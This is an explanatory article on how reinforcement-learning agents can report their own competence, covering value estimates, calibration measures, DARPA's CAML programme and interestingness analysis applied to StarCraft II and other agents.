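# Reinforcement-learning agents that report their own capabilities and limitations

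## What a competency report is and why a standard reinforcement-learning agent cannot give one

A competency report is a statement by an autonomous agent, for a user, of what the agent can and cannot do, under which conditions and how reliably. Robotics papers also use the terms proficiency self-assessment and machine self-confidence. People need such a report when they have to decide whether to hand a task to the agent. In CU Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem* (2020), the aerospace engineer Eric Frew gives the example of a user who can send a package of medicine by drone or take it by car, which takes three times as long. The engineers who designed the drone generally know what it can do, his colleague Nisar Ahmed says in the same article, but the user does not.

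The difficulty is serious for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This training produces a rule for choosing actions, and even an excellent rule may contain nothing that a user could read as an estimate of the agent's chance of success or a warning about conditions where it could fail, such as a wet floor.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

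For example, a small wheeled robot might carry medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. At each step its software, the agent, receives an observation made up of a camera image, distance readings and a position on the map. From these the agent forms a state, its description of the current situation, and picks an action, such as forward, left, right or wait. The surroundings change in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer chose in advance. The designer might give +10 for a delivery, −1 for every step before it and −20 for a collision.

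A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for each step of delay. The discounted sum is called the return. With γ = 0.9, a run with rewards of −1, −1 and then +10 has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

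During training the agent tries actions, sees what they bring and shifts its policy towards those that led to higher returns. Many algorithms learn a value function alongside the policy:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | S₀ = s]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible runs in which the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. In practice the agent has only an estimate of this average, which in deep reinforcement learning comes from a neural network. A trace is a step-by-step log of a run's observations, actions, rewards and internal estimates.

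A standard reinforcement-learning agent cannot give a competency report because its training increases the return but does not reward accurate forecasts of its own success.

### An action for every situation

A policy is a function that returns an output for every input. In a typical network with four possible actions, the last layer turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to one. There is no fifth output for "unfamiliar" unless a designer adds one. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) states that a deployed agent "will always select one action at each step".

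Suppose the hospital now installs a glass door, and the robot never encountered glass in training. The network computes an action in front of the door just as it does in an empty corridor. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with prior data, calls neural networks' predictions outside their training data undefined, meaning that nothing in training has determined what they should be. The action may happen to be right, but the fact that the network produced it does not guarantee that.

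More training of the same kind would not help. According to *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even an agent with infinite data and computation would learn only how to solve its training task, and what it learned may not apply to a different one. The paper's example is an agent that has mastered long division and must then navigate a complex space.

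The agent also cannot look up the reasons for its actions. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to how learning handles delayed reward. Training spreads the +10 for a delivery back over the turns and waits that preceded it, which leaves the agent with a preference for certain actions but no record of how that preference arose.

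### Why a high value or a decisive choice is not a chance of success

A value function makes a poor self-report because it forecasts return, which combines several things. Without discounting, a very short route that ends in a delivery nine times out of ten and in a collision otherwise has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, if its time penalty is negligible. A longer route that never fails but takes three steps, at a penalty of 1 each, also has a value of 10 − 3 = 7. The value alone therefore cannot distinguish a 90% chance of arrival from certainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the failure of expected values to show the uncertainty of the return among the known weaknesses of value-based methods. Distributional methods address this by learning the whole spread of returns, but they are more complex to train.

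The estimate may also be wrong as a forecast of return, and it is often too high. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the next available actions. If three actions are all truly worth 5 and noisy estimates put them at 4, 5 and 6, the algorithm uses the 6, and the error carries into the next round of estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Double DQN, a variant in which one network selects the action and another evaluates it, cut this overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. The survey also reports that a network can reach almost zero training loss while its values remain arbitrarily inaccurate over the full range of states, so a low training loss does not show that the agent's estimate for the glass door is accurate.

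*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) lists other causes of inaccurate value estimates: data from an earlier policy or a changed environment, computation that stops early, and models too restricted to fit the true values. The paper concludes that value estimates can be highly informative, in that better situations tend to get higher numbers, even when the numbers are on the wrong scale. A competency report can therefore draw partly on these estimates, provided that somebody checks them against actual outcomes.

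How strongly a policy favours one action is also an unreliable sign of whether the agent will succeed. Sequeira and colleagues compute a measure of this preference, among several other numbers, at each step of a trace. Their "confidence" is 1 − 2J, where J is the normalised entropy of the action probabilities. J measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1 when all actions are equally likely, so confidence ranges from 1 down to −1. If the hospital robot has four actions and two of them lead to equally good corridors, the policy might give each of those 50%. J is then 0.5 and confidence is 0, even though the delivery is practically certain either way. In front of the glass door, the policy might put 97% on "forward" and 1% on each alternative. Confidence is then about 0.76, even though the robot is about to collide with the door.

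Researchers disagree about how well a policy's entropy measures uncertainty. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) uses high entropy to flag unfamiliar states, on the hypothesis that training lowers entropy in the states the agent visits, because acting well mostly means not acting at random. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) rejects entropy as a reliable measure, because reinforcement learning often has no single correct action and a low probability for one action need not mean the agent is uncertain. The hypothesis also explains only why entropy would be low in familiar states, while a detector also needs it to be high in unfamiliar ones. *XQCfD* had to use a special network architecture to make the policy fall back to even probabilities in unfamiliar states. Even where the method works, it reports that a state is unfamiliar,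 not how likely the agent is to succeed.

### Competence against a standard

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of competence that best suits a competency report. It defines competence as the degree to which an agent can meet a competency standard in a given context. The agent is the software, including its algorithms, models and data. The context is everything the agent works in, including the hardware, the physical setting and conditions such as weather or traffic. The competency standard is the benchmark that the outcomes of interest, such as delivery time or the number of damaged goods, have to meet. An evaluator, who may be a user, a designer, an official or another program, provides this standard.

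Their running example is a doughnut truck that must cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang. If the dispatcher shortens the time limit or adds a waypoint far from the goal, the predicted chance of success should fall, even though the software has not changed.

To illustrate the same point with numbers, suppose the hospital robot has made 200 runs from the pharmacy to one ward, all in ordinary daytime conditions.

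| Competency standard | Runs that met the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives within 30 minutes in at least 90% of runs | 190 of 200 (95%) | Competent |
| Arrives within 15 minutes in at least 90% of runs | 150 of 200 (75%) | Not competent |
| Arrives within 15 minutes in at least 70% of runs | 150 of 200 (75%) | Competent |
| Arrives within 30 minutes, and nobody has to step aside, in at least 90% of runs | 164 of 200 (82%) | Not competent |

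The policy, the corridors and the runs are the same in all four rows, but a nurse waiting for an urgent drug and a manager planning the daily restocking can get opposite answers, both correct. The last row covers how the robot does its job as well as whether it arrives, and Israelsen and colleagues want every assessment to cover both. They also prefer reporting a margin to giving only a verdict, because five points above the standard, as in the first row, is a weaker recommendation than twenty would be.

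The reward function cannot replace the standard. It encodes the designer's preferences at the time of training, so if nobody thought then about people stepping aside, the return does not measure it. The context must be specified as carefully as the standard, because two hundred daytime runs do not show how well the agent performs on night shifts, when the cleaners have wet the floor.

### Before, during and after a task

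A user may want the report before, during or after the task, which Israelsen and colleagues call a priori, in situ and post hoc assessment. Before the run, the dispatcher decides whether to send the truck at all, using evidence from simulation or earlier runs. During the run, the agent may need to reassess after news of a closed road, and it can compare what is happening with what it forecast. Afterwards, the complete trace is available to help decide whether the software or the hardware needs an upgrade.

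In *Can You Do This?* (2020), Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues built dialogues for all three moments into a robot control architecture and demonstrated them on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They distinguish introspection, in which the robot determines what it can do, from self-assessment, in which it estimates how likely it is to accomplish a given task. Their proof of concept shows that such conversations are possible, but not how accurate the estimates are.

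### What a report requires

To report on its competency, an agent needs a record or a model of its own behaviour. Standard training provides some of the data. Murphy's outline of an agent, for example, includes a replay buffer, which stores past observations, actions and rewards. Sequeira and Gervasio add counters. If a robot has driven forward on a certain ramp 50 times and reached the top 41 times, its estimated chance of reaching the top is 41/50, or 82%. The record should come from the policy in use. In experiments in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates from training episodes tended to rise smoothly even where the true return dropped, while estimates from separate validation episodes followed the drops closely.

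The standard has to come from outside the agent, for the reasons given above. The agent also needs a way to notice unfamiliar conditions, because a record is evidence only about conditions like those it covers. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) states that an agent that does not know its current environment cannot know its competence there. The agent in that paper therefore treats an unknown environment differently from one where it is known to be incompetent. In an unknown environment, it asks a human how well it is doing and stores the answer. Where it is known to be incompetent, it can ask for help or return to a place where it is safe.

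Finally, the user has to understand the result, and a value of 6.2 means nothing to a ward nurse. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives a sample of what its software should produce: the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy in similar conditions, "manual override recommended". The sample includes a condition, a success rate, the amount of experience behind the rate and a suggested action. The amount of experience matters because it affects how precisely the rate is known. If the 80% means 80 successes in 100 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 71% and 87%.

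### When a report is accurate, and when it is useful

An agent's perceived competence may differ from its actual competence, as Israelsen and colleagues stress, so a report's confidence is not evidence that the report is good. Several measures help distinguish good reports from bad ones, and they can all be illustrated with an invented example in which the hospital robot receives 100 jobs. It completes 54 of the 60 jobs that stay on one floor and 16 of the 40 that need the lift, for a total of 70.

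A robot's reports are calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance. If a robot succeeds at 90% of same-floor jobs, 40% of lift jobs and 70% of jobs overall, it is calibrated whether it reports 70% for every job or reports 90% for same-floor jobs and 40% for lift jobs.

Discrimination is how well a report gives higher probabilities to the jobs that succeed than to those that fail. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The uniform 70% report scores 0.5, while the report that distinguishes the lift scores 0.79.

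The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It measures how accurate the forecasts are, not how well the robot performs the task, so a robot that fails every time and always reports a 0% chance of success has a perfect score.

Appropriate reliance means that the user delegates when the agent is likely to do well, and withholds the task or takes back control when it is not. Suppose a porter needs 6 minutes to carry a package, a failed robot run takes 20 minutes of staff time, and a successful run takes none. Delegating then saves staff time on average if the chance of failure times 20 is less than 6, which means the chance of success is above 70%. The last column of the table shows the staff time for all 100 jobs if the user follows the report.

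| Report | AUROC | Brier score | Staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every job | 0.50 | 0.21 | 600 |
| 90% on one floor, 40% with the lift | 0.79 | 0.15 | 360 |
| 99% on one floor, 80% with the lift | 0.79 | 0.22 | 600 |

The uniform report is truthful but useless, because at 70% both choices take the same time on average, and the total is 600 minutes whether the robot or the porter does all the jobs. The overconfident report ranks the jobs as well as the accurate one does, but it puts the lift jobs above the threshold, so the user delegates them and 24 fail. This error is called misuse, and the reverse, in which a user keeps jobs that the robot would have done well, is called disuse.

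Someone who compares the overconfident report with the results can correct it by relabelling 99% as 90% and 80% as 40%. Relabelling cannot improve the uniform report, because it gives every job the same number. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a general version of this for value functions, showing that recalibration can correct the scale of a prediction but cannot recover information the prediction has lost. They add that calibration has been studied comparatively little for long-run value estimates, although it has long been routine for classifiers. Whether real users follow even a good report has to be tested separately.

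### The DARPA programme

Much of the work on competency reports goes back to Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a funding programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in January 2019. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the programme's aim with a passenger who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done so fewer than 100 times.

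DARPA's solicitation, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, followed in February. It called for systems that remember their experiences and the conditions in which they had them. The systems were also to summarise their behaviour as strategies, in rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly", and to combine both kinds of knowledge into competency statements that people can understand. Demonstrations on military platforms were planned for the last year of the four-year programme.

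Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists contracts from September and October 2019 with SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems, worth $20.9 million in total. Other recipients included the Draper laboratory, which led a $3.9 million project with the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Texas at Austin. The five-factor self-confidence framework of Israelsen and Ahmed is closely related to that project. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes another project, with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin, on a robot that navigates a university campus. The programme was apparently still running in March 2023, when DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a page from the Pentagon's testing office, described it in the present tense. DARPA's *CAML*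 now marks it as complete.

DARPA asked the teams to measure four properties of the reports. Coverage is the share of the conditions that affect competence that the system identifies, correctness is whether it predicts their effect, fidelity is the accuracy of the predicted performance, and reliability is whether the agent maintains the stated level of performance. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report more than 95% coverage for the BAE system. Correctness was 90% when the system had to name the single strategy that the agent would use. Fidelity rose from 80% to 99% when the system could use its full description of the conditions instead of a coarse summary. For reliability, they give a sample requirement but no figure. The agent assessed was a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles in 80,000 simulated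 images in rain, snow, dusk and darkness. It judged one image at a time, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next.

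## Measuring competence from the agent's own record of behaviour

The record of an agent's choices can supply evidence for a competency report. Interestingness analysis, a method from the research institute SRI International, summarises each step of this record in a few numbers called interestingness dimensions, which help people find moments likely to be informative about the agent's competence. An analyst runs the trained agent many times and saves a trace of every run. At each step, the software also queries the agent's networks for the probabilities that the policy gives to the available actions and for the return that the value function predicts, and it calculates the dimensions from these outputs. The analyst then looks for patterns, such as groups of similar runs or a sudden change within one run.

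### Counting visits and choices

The method began with simple counts of the agent's behaviour. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed analysing the task, then the agent's behaviour in it, then combinations of the two. Sequeira and Gervasio developed the idea in 2020 for tabular agents, which meet so few distinct states that software can keep a separate entry for each. The software counts how often the agent visits a state, which actions it takes there and which states follow. It uses these counts and the agent's value estimates to pick out "interestingness elements", the situations or sequences that a person should look at.

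Visit counts identify the most and least common states, but a low count is ambiguous. If the hospital robot has seldom used a loading ramp, it may have explored the ramp too little, or it may have learned to avoid it after bad experiences there.

Execution certainty applies the evenness measure J to the actions the agent took in a state. In their experiments, Sequeira and Gervasio called a state certain if J was at most 0.1 and uncertain if it was at least 0.85. If the counters run during training, they include early exploration, so a state can look uncertain because it was hard to learn, even if the finished policy always takes the same action there.

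The software uses the value estimates to find local maxima and minima. A state is a local maximum if its value is at least as high as that of every state the agent has seen follow it, and a local minimum if its value is no higher than any of theirs. The software then links states by their observed transitions and uses a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find likely sequences from a minimum to a maximum, which show how the agent gets out of difficulty. The paper's printed formula for the probability of such a sequence adds the step probabilities, but they should be multiplied. Two steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, not 1.8.

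Sequeira and Gervasio applied the analysis to three agents that play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river to reach a lilypad. The strongest agent reached level 4.6 on average and had 33 certain states, while the weakest never got past level 1 and had two. The strongest agent also had larger prediction errors, averaging 270 compared with 30 for the weakest. They attribute this to the strong agent meeting situations in which one move decided whether the reward was very high or very low. A low prediction error can therefore mean that an agent has rarely tried anything difficult.

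The weakest agent had also learned the wrong goal, because its designers had made its penalty for dying in the river fifty times as large as the other two agents'. An element called "contradictory goals" revealed this. The designer lists the situations that count as goals, and the software checks whether the agent's local maxima are on the list. None of this agent's three maxima were on it, and its highest-valued situation was at the edge of the map, with water ahead and a car behind. The check works because the designer supplies a standard from outside the agent, which all the later dimensions lack.

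### Five numbers for each step

Counters are of little use when an agent's observations are images, because exactly the same image rarely occurs twice. The 2022 version by Sequeira and colleagues therefore calculates its measures from the policy and value networks. It has five main dimensions, each scaled from −1 to 1.

| Dimension | Formula at step t | A high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V₀₁(sₜ) − 1 | The predicted return is high compared with the rest of the record |
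| Confidence | 1 − 2J | The policy strongly favours few actions |
| Goal Conduciveness | sin(arctan(ρ · dV₀₁/dt)) | The predicted return is rising fast |
| Incongruity | (rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)) / reward range | The last step went better than predicted |
| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 | The policy's top action is far ahead of its second choice |

V₀₁ is the value estimate, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all the traces becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. J is the normalised entropy −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where n is the number of actions and pᵢ is the probability of each. p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, and ρ is a scaling factor of 100.

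If the hospital robot's value estimates range from −20 to 10, an estimate of 6.2 becomes 0.87 after rescaling and gives a Value of 0.75. The scale is relative, so even an agent that fails every task gets a Value of 1 when its estimate is highest. Sequeira and colleagues designed the dimensions so that software could compute them during a task. For Value, the lowest and highest estimates therefore have to come from earlier runs.

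Goal Conduciveness measures how fast the rescaled value is changing, based on the most recent estimates. It converts the slope x to sin(arctan x), which equals x/√(1 + x²) and so always lies between −1 and 1. A rise of 0.01 per step, or 1% of the whole range, gives 0.71, and a rise of 0.05 gives 0.98. Larger rises all give values close to 1, so they are hard to tell apart.

Incongruity is the temporal-difference error, which many learning algorithms already use. It is the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the earlier prediction. Suppose the robot's value network predicts a return of 8, and the robot then hits a door, which gives a reward of −20 and ends the run. The error is −20 + 0 − 8 = −28, and dividing by the reward range of 30 gives −0.93. If the network had predicted −20 just before the collision, Incongruity would be 0. Incongruity therefore measures how unexpected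 an event is, whether or not it is harmful.

### What Confidence and Riskiness measure

Suppose the policy gives its four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, and dividing it by log 4, or 1.39, gives a J of about 0.68. Confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.68 = −0.36, and Riskiness is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2.

A Confidence of −0.36 is negative only because the action probabilities have more than half of the maximum entropy. It does not mean that the agent will probably fail. With four actions, the leading action must have a probability of about 81% for Confidence to reach zero, if the others share the rest equally. Confidence also depends on the number of actions. A leading action with a probability of 70% gives a Confidence of −0.76 with two actions and −0.10 with ten, so Confidence is a poor basis for comparing agents that have different numbers of actions.

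Riskiness is meant to show how much damage a wrong action could do. For agents that estimate a value for each action, Sequeira and colleagues recommend subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's, which does address this. Their own agent learned no such values, so they used the gap between the two highest action probabilities. They say that the result is usually close to Confidence but may help to identify a particularly undesirable action. The formula cannot identify such an action, because it uses only the two highest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 give a Riskiness of −0.8, and so do 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, although the policy rules out an action only in the first case.

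Action values can be wrong for actions that the agent has seldom tried, and the worst action is often one of these. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a value network overestimated actions outside its training data. Such an error could give a dangerous action almost as high a value as a safe one.

### Errors from the value network

Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity all depend on the value network, so its errors affect all three. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured these errors on a simulated walking robot. The network fitted its training target well, even on data it had not seen, but its estimates were off by about 50% from the policy's actual returns. The size of the error depends partly on training choices. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) studied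 PPO, a widely used algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot and found larger value errors when each update used the whole batch of data than when it used part of the batch.

A value network can also look well trained and still misjudge individual situations. *VinePPO* (2024) examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. To estimate the true value of each reasoning step, the researchers let the model continue from it 256 times and averaged the results. The value network often rated hopeless steps as good and promising ones as bad. For most of the training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of a value network's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. These figures may not apply to robots.

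Rescaling keeps Value the same if the network doubles every estimate or adds 5 to each, but it doesn't correct the error if the network ranks a bad situation above a good one. A single extreme estimate can also distort the scale. If one estimate is 100 and all others lie between 0 and 10, every other step gets a Value of −0.8 or lower.

Incongruity can miss a large error. If the network overestimates every situation by 5 and γ is 0.99, the overestimate changes the temporal-difference error by only 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 at each step until the run ends. Incongruity can therefore be near zero because successive predictions agree with each other, even if they are all wrong.

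### The StarCraft II study

Sequeira and colleagues tried the five dimensions on a combat task in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The agent commands a Blue force, which starts at the bottom of a map and has to destroy an enemy command centre at the top. Obstacles may block any of the three lanes between them. The two side lanes contain guarded buildings, and defeating the guards usually brings reinforcements. A factory provides tanks, and a starport provides Banshees, aircraft that attack ground targets. Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the enemy has no anti-aircraft units defending the command centre. Blue starts with infantry, either Marines or Marauders, and the starting numbers, obstacles and enemy forces vary randomly between games.

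The agent gives a separate order to each of the four unit types, so Confidence and Riskiness each have one value per type plus an average. With the other three dimensions, this makes 13 numbers per step.

The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of 1,000 games, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. Its Confidence was high for orders to the aircraft and low for orders to the tanks, and fell on average as the games went on. Average value estimates and accumulated rewards declined after the early part of the games. Sequeira and colleagues take this to mean that the agent usually achieves what it can in the first half and then wanders about, losing a little reward at each step.

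### Grouping similar games

The next stage was to group the games using only the interestingness numbers. Games differ in length and pace, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. If two robots make the same delivery but one waits at a door for three steps, all its later steps are out of line with the other's. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one step in a trace match several steps in another. The distance between the sequences 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 is then zero. With several dimensions, the distance between two matched steps is the Euclidean distance between their sets of numbers.

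A hierarchical clustering algorithm used these distances to merge the games into larger groups. To choose the number of groups, Sequeira and colleagues computed the silhouette coefficient, which compares a game's distance to others in its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Eight groups scored best, but one of them contained a single game, so they analysed the second-best solution, which had seven groups. The table shows the average values for each group.

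| Typical course of the game | Value | Confidence | Goal Conduciveness | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the command centre or a side building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Marines attack an undefended command centre, or die attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Marines gain tanks and die in another attack, and the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
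| Marines gain aircraft, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Marines gain aircraft, then all die (three games) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Marines clear both side buildings and gain tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −0.17 |

The main division was between games that started with Marines and games that started with Marauders. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that starting unit type is a competency-controlling condition, meaning a feature that determines whether the agent does well or badly. They draw the same conclusion about access to aircraft, because the two groups with aircraft have far higher Values than the rest. In all three groups with tanks, Confidence is low and units end up wandering, which suggests that the agent never learned what to do with tanks and needs more training with them.

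Confidence is less useful for telling good games from bad ones. It averages 0.36 in the main group where aircraft destroy the command centre and 0.31 in a group where many Marines may die attacking a side building. Riskiness adds almost nothing to Confidence, since the two never differ by more than 0.14 and rank the groups in nearly the same order. Sequeira and colleagues also write that Incongruity reveals groups in which the agent clearly over- or underestimated a situation, but the group averages all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which only weakly supports this.

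A competency report needs the success rate under each condition as well as the groups. The paper describes the outcomes in words but gives no success rate for any group. The starting units might affect the pattern of the numbers more than the chance of winning. Access to aircraft has another drawback as a condition, because the agent gets them only by capturing a starport during the game. A user deciding before the game would need to know how often the agent wins on maps with a starport.

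The algorithm sorted the games into groups, but the researchers had to examine events and behaviour in each group to work out what its games had in common. The number of groups is also partly a choice. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applied time warping and hierarchical clustering to the sequences of states in several simulated tasks. A simple task in which a car has to climb a hill gave three or four behaviour patterns, depending on the threshold for merging clusters. A simulated walking robot gave hundreds, even at a threshold of 30% of the largest merging distance.

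The results also depend on the amount of data. A reproduction of an earlier clustering study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), recovered the three original behaviours in a grid world with two different algorithms. Another behaviour appeared with 60 runs but not with 250. In two more complex environments, the groups differed from the original study's. An analyst should therefore check that a supposed condition still appears when the threshold or sample changes, and then test it in new runs.

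Grouping whole games can also hide a weakness that affects only part of each game. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead divides runs into segments by grouping states that are close together and often follow one another. In a grid world, this method separated crossing lava, exploring near a wall and approaching the goal. For a simulated running robot, it separated slow walking, fast running and transitions that led to instability. A report could use segments like these to show which part of a task goes wrong, though somebody still has to name them and measure how well the agent does in each.

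### Tracing the numbers back to the task

Sequeira and colleagues then asked which features of the game made a dimension high or low. They described each step with 529 features that a person can understand, such as the health of each force or its distance from the command centre. For each of the 13 numbers, they trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict it from these features. They used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, to divide each prediction among the features.

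A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts an average Value of 0.1 for the hospital robot. The prediction rises to 0.5 if only the nearness of the ward is added, falls to −0.1 if only the broken lift is added, and is 0 with both. The nearness of the ward adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.25. The broken lift subtracts 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its contribution is −0.35. The two contributions sum to −0.1, which is the full change from 0.1 to 0.

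For Value in StarCraft II, the most important features were the distance to the command centre and the enemy, the health of both forces, and whether Blue was attacking the command centre. These results are plausible but not very surprising. The method is more informative about unusual moments, which the researchers found by looking for values far outside the normal range. In one game, Confidence in the orders to the aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had stopped attacking the command centre and turned away, while Blue units had begun to fight enemy Marauders. The SHAP values pointed to the same events. Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the aircraft, which usually attack the command centre alone, had been drawn into helping the ground troops.

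They suggest that a user could tell the ground troops to avoid fights when aircraft are available, or retrain the agent with a different reward, but they did not test either remedy. The explanation is also uncertain, because SHAP explains the predictions of the decision-tree model, which may rely on features that the agent's policy does not use. Some of the 529 features describe the agent's own orders and movements, so the aircraft turning away may be another sign of the agent's indecision rather than its cause. A stronger test would replay the situation with and without the enemy Marauders and check whether Confidence and the outcome change.

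The decision-tree models could not predict Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity well, so the researchers left both out of this analysis. Both dimensions depend on several successive steps, but each model's input was a single step. The method therefore could not explain the two dimensions meant to signal sudden changes and surprises. The other models' test accuracy may overstate how well they work on new games, because the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the steps to training and the rest to testing. Most test steps therefore had near-identical neighbours from the same game in the training data. Holding back whole games for testing would give a more reliable measure.

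### The IxDRL toolkit

*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) turned the method into a toolkit for more kinds of agents. The toolkit handles continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint, by replacing J with a measure of spread suited to continuous distributions. Its viewer lets users play back runs, sort them by their average on a dimension and see how the numbers change over time. The paper also adds two dimensions, Stochasticity and Familiarity, for agents that learn more than a policy and a single value estimate.

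Stochasticity is meant to show how much chance affects the result of an action. It requires an agent that predicts a whole distribution of returns, divided into K ordered levels. The formula is the average over all actions of 1 − 4|D − 0.5|, where D = 2Σdₖ/(K − 1) and dₖ is either the total probability of all levels up to k or 1 minus that total, whichever is smaller. D is 0 if one return is certain, about 0.5 if all returns are equally likely, and 1 if the best and worst returns each have a 50% chance. Stochasticity is therefore close to 1 for an even spread, but the riskiest possible action, a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and worst returns, gets the same score of −1 as a certain return.

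Familiarity is more promising as a warning about unfamiliar situations. It requires several models, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience to predict the next state. Their predictions should agree where experience is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. With K models, Familiarity is 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(i, j), where d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If the predictions of five models all differ from one another by 0.1, Familiarity is 0.84. In front of the hospital's new glass door, the models might disagree, which would lower Familiarity, but they could also all predict an open corridor, and it would stay high.

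Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three agents, but Familiarity was available for only one, which controls a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Its average Familiarity was close to 1. The agent was tested in the environment where it had trained, so the result does not show whether Familiarity falls when conditions change.

For the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, they grouped 1,000 runs by their average numbers. Dividing the runs into 14 groups scored best on the silhouette coefficient, but they chose five to make the group sizes more balanced. In each of two groups, one with 70 runs and the other with 63, all the runs had the same score and length. These 133 runs appear to repeat two sequences of play, so counting them as independent evidence would overstate how precisely the record shows the agent's success rate.

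Breakout also shows why a low Value can be hard to interpret. The lowest average occurred in runs late in the game, when few bricks remained and the agent eventually lost its last lives. A low predicted return could mean that the agent is about to lose, or that little reward is left because most of the bricks are gone.

### Whether low Confidence means that the agent needs help

Sequeira and Gervasio present low Confidence as a good opportunity to ask a person for guidance, but their results show that it does not reliably indicate poor performance. The Hopper agent performed very well, with an average total reward of 3,415 and little variation between runs, yet its average Confidence was −0.8. The StarCraft II agent won only 36% of its games and had an average Confidence near 0. The size of this gap means little because Confidence is calculated differently for continuous and discrete actions.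 Even so, a user who took −0.8 as a sign that the agent needed guidance would constantly interrupt a highly competent agent.

Within a hop, Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. This suggests that Confidence may be better used to show when the choice of action matters. In other cases, low Confidence may only reflect a choice between equally good actions, like the hospital robot's two corridors. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the same pattern in successful runs of robots that learned from demonstrations.

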